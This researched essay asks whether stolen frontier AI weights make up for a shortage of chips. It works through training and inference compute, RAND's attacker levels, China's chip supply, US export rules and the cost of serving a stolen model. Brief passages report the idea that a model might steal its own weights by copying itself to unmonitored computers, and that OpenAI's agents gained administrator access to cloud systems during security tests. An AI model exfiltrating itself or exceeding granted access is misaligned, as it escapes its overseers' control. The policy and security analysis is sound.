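# Whether stolen frontier AI model weights can make up for a lack of computing power

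## What does a thief get with a model's weights, and what is still missing?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training material well. The weights then determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and let customers reach those models only through the internet. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips and software could run the model outside the developer's control.

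Governments care about such theft because the file costs so much to produce. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money pays for computing power, or compute, which governments also try to control directly. The United States, for example, restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A stolen file might let a state, company or group get around a shortage of chips. Whether it would, and by how much, depends on what the file contains and what is missing from it.

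### Weights, tokens and compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about four tokens to every three English words. A model's size is its number of parameters, which here means its weights. Many large models consist of many parallel blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so only a fraction of the parameters, called the active parameters, are used for each token. Developers rarely publish these figures for their best models, so the arithmetic here uses an invented one, called the example model. It has 8 trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active per token, and its developer trained it on 100 trillion tokens.

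Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A developer uses compute for training, the long run that produces the weights, and for inference, running the finished model to get answers or work from it. The developer also uses a good deal of compute for experiments, the trial runs and research that staff do to learn how to train the model.

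Two rules of thumb turn a model's size into a compute bill. In inference, the chip multiplies each active parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, so every token costs about two operations per active parameter. The example model therefore needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Training costs three times as much per token. After each forward pass the machine works back through the network to calculate how every weight should change, and this backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward one. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training run comes to

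6 × (4 × 10^11 active parameters) × (10^14 tokens) = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, nominally performs about 10^15 operations per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40% of the nominal rate, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The training run then takes 6 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 19,000 years on a single chip, and a thief who steals the weights avoids having to do that computation.

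### What is in the file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, focuses on the weights because they combine all the costly inputs to a model, namely compute, training data and improvements in method. The report cites estimates that the compute cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. Recreating the weights would require all of these inputs, but according to RAND, someone who already has a copy needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fill in, and compute for inference, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

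RAND also had a practical reason to focus on weights, because security measures are more likely to work for them than for architectures or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many of the staff have to know it. Training data often come from public sources. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file.

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that produced the study, made the same case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo said a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more counting talent and infrastructure, while what the thief still has to find is "fairly small potatoes" by comparison. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, goes further and calls access to the weights "functionally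 equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

A faithful copy of a model's weights, run in the same way, has the abilities of the original. But the developer has much more than the weights. It has the chips, and the serving software that splits a model across many chips and schedules thousands of requests at once. It has the tools around the model, such as search, a place to run code, and the programs that let the model work on one task for hours. It also has the training code, the data, the records of what failed and the people who remember why, all of which it will use to build the next model. None of this is in the weights, apart from what a skilled reader can infer about the architecture.

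The closest legal comparison is an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that these releases generally come without the training code or the datasets. People who download such a model can run it and adapt it, but they cannot retrace how its developer made it. A thief who took only the weights would be in much the same position, or a slightly worse one, because some open-weight releases, such as Meta's Llama, include code for running the model.

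It is hard to say how much worse off a thief would be without knowing the model's architecture. In an online forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant thought a thief could learn a good deal from the weights file, since it normally lists each block of numbers with its size and often a descriptive name. Another guessed that rebuilding the rest could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had included. The same participant recalled that Google's Gemma took real effort to get working, even with a paper describing it and a (faulty) implementation. These are informal guesses, and the range is too wide to settle much. A more useful point from the discussion is that a thief who could reach the weights could very likely reach part of the code too. If so,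 not knowing the architecture would probably only delay the thief, and the lasting problem would be a lack of chips.

### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish a stock, an amount in hand such as savings, from a flow, an amount per unit of time such as wages. Weights are a stock of past compute. They store the result of the developer's 19,000 chip-years of arithmetic in a file of 8 terabytes, at one byte per parameter. A shortage of chips is a shortage of flow, because anyone short of chips can do fewer operations per second for as long as the shortage lasts.

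Stolen weights substitute for compute when they let the thief do something that would otherwise have taken more chips, or more time on the same chips. They replace all the compute used to train the stolen model, since the thief does not have to repeat the training run. But they do not reduce the compute needed to run the model. Each token of the example model takes 8 × 10^11 operations, for the thief as for the developer.

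How much a thief saves depends heavily on how many chips it has. The table below shows how long fleets of different sizes would take to train the example model, and how much inference each could do afterwards, relative to a fleet of 100 chips.

| H100-class chips owned | Time to train the example model | Capacity to run it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 190 years | 1 |
| 10,000 | about 1.9 years | 100 |
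| 100,000 | 69 days | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 days | 10,000 |

Theft therefore saves the most time for those least able to use the model widely. A group with 100 chips gets a model it could never have made, but has only 100 chips to run it on. An owner of a million chips could use the model across a whole economy, but the theft saves that owner only a week. Newer chips are faster than the H100, which shortens all the times in proportion and doesn't change the comparison between owners.

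The 190-year training time overstates the lead that theft would give someone with 100 chips. Nobody with so few chips would begin such a run. They would download the best open-weight model for free, so they would gain only the difference between that model and the stolen one. Training time is a more realistic measure for the middle of the table, because a state with 100,000 chips might attempt the run. Theft would give such a state the equivalent of 69 days of computing on all its chips, but only once, while a rival with a million chips does that much computing every week.

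A thief needs little besides the weights for narrow misuse, but needs much more to use a model on the scale of an industry. RAND treats inference as a minor item, and Nevo called the compute involved "negligible". Nevo's main worry was that somebody would use a stolen model to do something terrible, which may take few tokens. At RAND's 2024 price of at most half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens would cost at most $5,000. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so once the holder of the example model has put 300 trillion tokens through it, inference has used as much compute as the entire training run. At half a cent per thousand, those tokens would cost $1.5 billion. That price also comes from companies with large and efficient fleets, and a thief with a small one may not match it.

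The training calculation leaves out experiments. Before the final run, the developer will have trained many smaller models to choose the architecture, data mix and settings, and some of those attempts will have failed. An imitator starting from scratch would have to repeat part of this work, so stealing the model saves more than the table shows. The calculation also treats training as one uniform run, although Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. The thief gets the results of the experiments in the weights, but not most of what the staff learned from them, including the unpublished training methods.

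### Why steal weights at all?

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, covers the possible motives for theft in seven entries. The list is still useful because the entries differ so much in how much compute they require. The two that bear most directly on compute describe things a thief would not gain, and a reader objected in the comments that these are reasons against stealing.

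The first is profit from selling access to the model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale, so Banerjee doubts it could compete with OpenAI on price. It might do so with a stolen model that offers unusually good value and has not yet been released, but Banerjee assumes the developer would then release the model and undercut the thief. The stock and flow problem applies here too, since both sides hold the same weights and the side with more chips wins the customers.

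Banerjee also expects a thief to lack insight into AI research. The weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief might extract secrets by questioning the model. The same commenter doubted that current models contain much of this material. Banerjee adds that a thief who reached the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too, which would make the theft more valuable without making the weights more informative.

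A thief might also have other motives. They could strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, and some of this misuse needs few chips. Activists could publish the weights out of conviction, which would take them hardly any compute and make the stolen model open-weight for everybody else. A thief could sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million. Banerjee is sceptical of that price because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, and the buyer would face the same two limits as the thief. The model might also steal its own weights by copying itself to computers that nobody monitors, but it would still need chips to run on.

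The last motive for theft is early access to a model that its developer is still keeping for internal use. Banerjee sees decent value in this if the model speeds up AI research, and gives the example of a system that makes its owner's research five times as fast. The stolen weights might then also help the thief get more progress out of each chip. Of the motives listed, this one has the most at stake for a state that wants to catch up, and the research could use as many chips as the state can find.

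A thief who could steal every new model as it appeared would come closer to having a steady supply, at least of finished models. Banerjee raises the possibility that attackers "might only have 'one chance'", because developers would tighten security after a theft. But Banerjee would not be surprised if attackers had many chances.

### Has anyone done it?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have come to light in 2026. However, RAND is sure that one leading model has leaked permanently and says a second may have. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that appeared in early 2024.

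The nearest thing to a test in 2026 came in October, when US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it lost no weights, source code or customer data in the incident (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). No plea had been reported by mid-October, and no court has found anyone guilty. Banerjee's idea that the model itself could be the thief has also become less far-fetched. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's own AI agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

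The absence of confirmed thefts is fairly weak evidence that none has happened, because victims may not know about a theft or may keep quiet about it. Nevo recalled that in the SolarWinds affair, which Nevo attributed to a Russian espionage group, the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets, including several US government departments. OpenAI kept quiet after hackers got into its internal messaging systems in early 2023. The press revealed the breach the following year, and ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reported that the intruders had taken details about the design of the company's technology from a staff forum.

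The record does show theft of know-how. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential material on AI for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

A developer can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say this significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their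 training costs. Unlike a thief of weights, however, a company that distils still needs the chips to train its own model.

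## Who could steal frontier weights, and how short of compute are they?

An actor that can steal model weights may not have the chips to use them. Breaking into an AI company takes hackers, spies and patience. North Korea has very successful hackers but hardly any AI chips, whereas a large American AI company has the chips but would find it hard to mount a serious espionage operation. The six Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models have enough chips to train models of their own, but a criminal gang does not.

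### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time, money and existing access they can put into one operation. Attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. The table uses the summary of these levels in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background piece for AI 2027, which is a scenario by a group of forecasters about how AI might develop over the next few years.

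| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | One or a few | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or low-priority attacks | One or a small group | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Leading criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
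| 4 | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups on standard operations | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | About 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate what states can do. A state has already paid for its tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND gives some idea of these standing investments. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, and a former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. States carry out over 100 level 4 operations a year, but level 5 operations are rare even for the most advanced states.

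Dean counts a company as secure against a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping attackers at that level from stealing its best model's weights within two months. In April 2025 Dean guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic met this standard only for level 2, partly because around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily research, and that Google might have met it for level 3. The standard is demanding, since a company that stopped nine attempts out of ten would still fail it. The guesses are more than a year and a half old, and Dean expected the companies to improve during 2026.

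Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, though people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. The experts RAND interviewed agreed fairly well about what attackers at levels 1 to 3 can do. They agreed much less about levels 4 and 5, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers most likely to succeed.

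None of this measures how many chips a thief has. The billion dollars at level 5 is for stealing the weights, and the chips to run the model come out of a separate budget.

### China's chips

China matters most because it could mount a level 5 operation and has a large AI industry that could use the stolen weights. Its AI companies nevertheless have far less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. But MiniMax and Zhipu are fairly small, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can buy much more compute. The comparison is therefore a better guide to China's independent labs than to what the country could gather for a single project.

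Epoch AI guesses, weakly, that the overall compute gap between the two countries had not changed much up to early 2026. It doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls and limited domestic production hold the Chinese ones back. Beyond that it is much less sure. China might catch up in chipmaking, or find more chips to smuggle and rent. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. (Epoch AI also doubts that efficiency alone can close a tenfold gap in compute.)

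Chinese factories cannot yet make up for China's shortage of computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share could halve without any fall in its output if Nvidia's output doubled. Nvidia does not publish its output in H100 equivalents, but if it were 15 million in 2026, a round guess, Huawei's would be about 600,000. Quality is also a problem, because Chinese chipmakers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

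The Anthropic paper also cites a study estimating that, if the United States tightened its controls, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. China would then have about 8% of the two countries' total. Its actual share in 2026 is presumably higher, since the controls still had large gaps when the paper came out in May. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and argues for tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing both that the controls work and that the gaps matter. Epoch AI has a similar but more hesitant view of where the compute gap is heading.

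One of those gaps is smuggling. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the servers cost $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, this one alleged scheme involved about 50,000 to 60,000 chips, but the total number smuggled across all schemes is unknown.

### What the United States allows

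The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, has separate rules for selling chips into China, selling them to Chinese companies' branches abroad, and letting Chinese companies rent them abroad. All three changed or became clearer in 2026.

Sales into China became easier, at least on paper. BIS used to presume it would refuse a licence for chips as good as Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and anything weaker. The change doesn't cover Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that enough supply remains in the United States and have an American third party test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's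 *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The importer must vet its own customers and keep barred users, such as companies tied to foreign militaries, from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to records released by a House committee and reported in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. About 880,000 such chips could train the example model in about eight days.

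But most of the chips did not arrive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the committee's records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", and Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) still called deliveries negligible in July. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200, in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it had stopped shipping them by mid-November. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, the quarter's sales amount to between 80,000 and 100,000 chips. That is a small part of what BIS had approved, but enough to train the example model in under three months. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November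 that these older chips needed no further restrictions.

Since November 2023, a Chinese company's branch in another country, such as Malaysia, has needed a licence for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that set licensing terms for AI chips worldwide. Quartz (2026) reports that this may have let Chinese companies' overseas branches buy advanced chips, even Blackwells, without a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS closed this loophole on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 requirement had remained in force. Nobody has established how many chips the branches bought through the loophole in the intervening year, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance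 does not require data centres to stop using them.

Renting was simpler because it was legal until November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent in a third country the chips it could not buy at home. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

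BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies.

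"Significant" means more than 12 million units on a scale that BIS uses to rate chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, whether they are in one data centre or in several that work as one. Training the example model on that many would take 25 years. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to a Chinese lab that wants to train frontier models on rented chips, but less of one to a thief, who already has the trained model and might need to run only a few copies.

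The November rule also formally removed the only US export classification specific to AI model weights, in the same month that export law became stricter about chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced the classification, and the government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Stealing weights is still a crime.

China probably has access to a total of one to a few million H100-equivalents, though this is an estimate built on other estimates. Domestic production probably adds several hundred thousand a year, and legal imports and smuggling add at least tens of thousands more. The total also includes rented chips, chips bought by Chinese companies' foreign branches, and chips acquired in earlier years. No single lab has close to that many. The largest companies might have a few hundred thousand chips each and the smaller labs tens of thousands, most of them already in use. A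 thief working for the Chinese state could use more of the total if Beijing pooled its companies' chips, as Dean's scenario assumes.

### Smaller states, criminals and rival companies

There is much less to go on for everyone else, so the figures here come from budgets and rough prices.

Russia could probably mount a level 5 operation, as the SolarWinds affair suggests. Running a large model for long would be harder. Russian companies such as Yandex and Sberbank bought Nvidia chips before the 2022 sanctions, but since then Russia has had to rely mainly on smuggling and on what China will sell it. A fair guess is that it has between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of H100-class chips.

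North Korea probably has fewer AI chips. A tenth of its reported cyber budget would be $40 million to $80 million a year, enough to buy 1,000 to 2,000 chips at $40,000 each, including their servers. But smugglers charge more than list price, and a thousand AI chips need over a megawatt of reliable electricity, so North Korea seems about as likely to have hundreds of chips as thousands.

A criminal group that spent the full $1 million of a level 3 budget on the theft and found another $1 million for computing could buy about 25 chips. It could instead rent 100 chips for five and a half months, at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, if it found a provider that didn't vet its customers closely. A successful ransomware gang might afford ten times as much. The new limit on remote access would hardly affect such groups, since it applies to companies from particular countries and starts at several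 times the number of chips that most gangs could pay for.

Among potential thieves, rival companies vary most in how much compute they have. One of the American leaders may have a million chips or more and would save little training time by stealing weights, while a smaller company with 10,000 chips would save a great deal. RAND places industrial spies at level 3 of five, alongside disgruntled employees, and a company would most likely use insiders rather than hackers. It would also struggle to sell a stolen model openly without the original developer noticing. A rival with plenty of chips might gain more from unpublished training methods than from weights, and the methods are easier to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the same five levels to the theft of such methods, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

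A thief that "lacks compute" might have a hundred chips or a million. A gang with a hundred chips could never train a frontier model, but China could, and it is short of compute mainly in comparison with the United States. The table lists each actor's ability to steal weights and the number of chips it has. All the entries are estimates, and the chip numbers, which include rented chips, could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

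| Actor | Likely ability to steal (RAND level) | H100-class chips at its disposal (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| China, if the state pooled its companies' chips | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| A leading Chinese lab on its own | 3, or up to 5 with state help | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Russia | 5 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| North Korea | 4, perhaps 5 | 100 to 1,000 |
| A criminal group | 3 | 10 to 100 |
| A leading American rival | 3 | 1,000,000 or more |
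| A smaller rival company | 2 to 3 | 1,000 to 100,000 |

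## How much computing power does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

A thief needs about 100 H100-class chips to run the example model at a useful speed, and could rent them for around $10,000 a day. Most states could afford that, and so could a well-funded criminal group. Running the model at industrial scale takes tens of thousands of chips. Both chip counts depend on how much memory each chip has, how quickly it can read that memory, and how fast it calculates.

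### From memory to tokens

To run quickly, a model has to be stored in the fast memory attached to the chips. An H100 chip has 80 GB of it. The example model takes up 8 TB at one byte per parameter, which fills the memory of 100 chips. Each token uses only a small part of the model, but the next token may use a different part, so the thief has to keep all of it loaded.

The chips also need memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. If each token takes up 100 kilobytes, which is within the range of published models, a 50,000-token conversation needs 5 GB. Sixteen standard servers with eight H100s each have 10.2 TB of memory, enough for the weights and about 450 such conversations. A realistic minimum is therefore nearer 128 chips than 100, though some designs need much less cache. According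 to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), DeepSeek's V4, a large open-weight model from April 2026, cut the cache fiftyfold for million-token texts.

A criminal group that bought 25 chips could not fit the example model on them and would do better to rent chips. It could also keep the weights in the ordinary memory of a large server. This is cheaper but far slower, producing perhaps one or two tokens a second.

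Once the weights are loaded, the chips have to read them out of memory again and again as the model writes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes the time for each step to be the longer of two times, one for reading the weights and one for doing the arithmetic, because a chip can do both at once. An H100 reads at most 3.3 TB a second. With the example model spread over 100 chips,

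time to read all the weights = (8 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (100 × 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second) = 24 milliseconds

time for one token's arithmetic = (8 × 10^11 FLOP) ÷ (100 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 0.008 milliseconds.

Reading all the weights takes 3,000 times as long as the arithmetic for one token. However, the chips can read the weights once per step and use them to produce the next token for many conversations. Until there are about 3,000 conversations, each additional one adds almost no time to the step. When there are only a few, the chips can skip the blocks of the model that no current token needs. For a single conversation, they read just 5% of the weights per step.

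The links between chips add a further delay. No chip holds the whole model, so the chips must exchange intermediate results several times in each layer. In a server with eight H100s, each chip can send 450 GB a second to the others, but only 50 GB a second to chips in other servers. By Erdil's formula, an exchange across 100 chips takes about 27 microseconds even when there is little data to send. If the example model has 100 layers with four exchanges in each, that adds about 11 milliseconds to every step.

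The table combines the reading time and this delay for 100 chips at $10,000 a day. It leaves out the KV cache and assumes perfect software, so real speeds would be lower.

| Conversations at once | Share of weights read per step | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80 | 80 | $1,400 |
| 10 | 40% | 48 | 480 | $240 |
| 100 | 99% | 29 | 2,900 | $40 |
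| 440 | 100% | 28 | 12,500 | $9 |

A thief running one task pays about 150 times as much per token as a thief running 440 tasks at once. Both pay the same amount per day, though, and someone who badly wants one answer may not mind leaving most of the chips' capacity unused.

Tests on a single chip show the same waste. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) measured how fast an Nvidia A100 processed a batch of 512 tokens through models divided into different numbers of blocks, or experts. The chip performed 111.5 trillion operations a second with 8 experts, but only 7.8 trillion with 256. Each of the 256 experts processed only about 16 tokens, so the chip spent most of its time loading weights that it used for very little arithmetic. (The paper gives about 2 tokens per expert, but that ignores that each token goes to eight experts.) Recent frontier models probably have many experts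 too, so a thief who processed few tokens at a time would have the same problem.

### What the example model costs to run

If the chips did nothing but arithmetic at their nominal speed, 100 of them could produce 125,000 tokens of the example model a second. If they achieve 10% of that, they produce 12,500 tokens a second, or 1.08 billion a day. At $10,000 a day, a million tokens cost about $9.30. A thief who rented at $2.50 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for criminals, would pay $6,000 a day, or about $5.60 per million tokens.

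A guess of 10% utilisation is close to what engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow achieved when generating text with DeepSeek's R1 model. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they ran R1 on a machine with 384 linked Ascend chips and got 1,943 tokens a second from each chip. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so this was just under 10% of the chips' nominal speed. When the engineers required faster replies, with no more than 15 milliseconds between tokens, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip and utilisation to below 3%. Utilisation was about a third when the model was reading prompts, because it can process all the tokens of a prompt together.

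Huawei's percentages are relative to the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, which on an H100 is twice the 10^15 operations a second used here. Engineers as good as Huawei's might therefore get 25,000 tokens a second from the example model's 100 chips, while a less skilled team might get far fewer than 12,500. Erdil's calculation for GPT-4, based on a rumoured design, is close to the middle of this range. In it, 100 H100s serve 213 conversations at 61 tokens a second each, or about 13,000 tokens a second in total. At $2 per chip per hour, this costs $4.53 per million tokens.

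By either estimate, the thief pays less than the developer's customers do. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices at roughly $25 to $30 per million output tokens, compared with $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But those prices include profits and research costs, so the developers' running costs are lower. Shan and colleagues put the cost of running V4-Pro at under 16 cents per million output tokens on racks of Nvidia's GB300, a much newer chip than the H100. The example model has five times as many parameters, so if its cost rose in proportion, it would be about 80 cents, less than a tenth of what the thief pays on H100s.

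Nathan Lambert made a similar estimate for a real model in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert guessed that serving an 8-trillion-parameter model would take on the order of 100 H100s and cost something like $10,000 a day, and might be very slow. He warned readers not to treat these figures as ground truth. The model size was a guess based on Mythos's price, which was five times that of Opus, and on outside estimates of 3 to 5 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Dividing 8 TB of weights by the H100's 80 GB of memory also gives 100 chips, so the agreement with the example model confirms the arithmetic but not the size of Mythos.

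Lambert concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. That is true of individuals and small gangs, but $10,000 a day is a small sum for a state. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, which is over 10,000 times that amount per day.

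### Running a workforce

Suppose a thief wants to run 200,000 AI agents, each working on its own task and writing 50 tokens a second. Together they write 10 million tokens a second. If each chip produces 125 tokens a second, that takes 80,000 chips and costs $8 million a day, or about $2.9 billion a year. Each chip supports two and a half agents, so North Korea's few hundred chips might run about a thousand agents, and a Russian fleet of 10,000 chips might run about 25,000.

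A cluster of 100 H100s also can't generate 50 tokens a second in each conversation when fully loaded. To reach that speed, the thief would have to either spread each copy of the model over several hundred chips, so that each chip had less to read, or use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single step, keeping those it would have produced itself. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the output of a large Llama model at the same cost per token.

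Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. Either could have run 200,000 such agents on less than a tenth of its chips, while a leading Chinese lab might need all of its chips to do the same.

All these numbers depend heavily on utilisation.

| Utilisation | Tokens a day from 100 chips | Cost per million tokens | Chips for 200,000 agents |
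|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 million | $93 | 800,000 |
| 5% | 540 million | $19 | 160,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 billion | $9 | 80,000 |
| 20% | 2.2 billion | $4.60 | 40,000 |
| 40% | 4.3 billion | $2.30 | 20,000 |

The number of chips also depends on precision, meaning how many bytes store each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the example model takes up 16 TB and needs 200 chips. At half a byte, it takes up 4 TB and needs 50. Each of those 50 chips still has 80 GB to read per step, so the 50 produce about as many tokens as 100 did at one byte, which roughly halves the number of chips needed per token. The 200,000 agents then need about 40,000 chips. Rounding the weights this much can make a model worse, but often only slightly. Zuo and colleagues converted R1 to 8-bit integers and found its accuracy comparable to the official version on 16 benchmarks, and DeepSeek released V4-Pro with most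 of its weights already at half a byte. If the developer has already rounded its weights, the thief gets the saving without any work but cannot round them much further.

### Moving a model to unfamiliar chips

These estimates assume H100s and good software. The weights are the same numbers on any chip, but the software that runs them has to suit the chip. That software includes small programs called kernels, which engineers write for each operation in the model. A kernel that works well on an Nvidia chip may not run at all on one from AMD or Huawei.

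The release of DeepSeek V4 showed how much serving software matters, because everyone had the same weights and could run them on whatever chips they owned. Shan and colleagues measured performance from the day of release. On Nvidia chips, two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, worked immediately. On AMD's MI355X, the only working setup for serving several users gave each of them one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers then raised the chip's total output more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mainly by replacing slow general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip. Even on Nvidia's B200 chips, better software increased output by about 1.7 times in six weeks.

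Nvidia's own serving program had a less obvious fault. Its code set one of the model's dimensions to 4,096, which was right for V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, but V4-Pro needed 7,168. When the mismatch produced an error message, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised it. For more than a week, the program ran V4-Pro without crashing but gave corrupted answers. A thief could easily make similar mistakes with a stolen model whose design is unpublished. But if the model is already on sale, the thief can catch many of them by comparing the stolen copy's answers with the original's.

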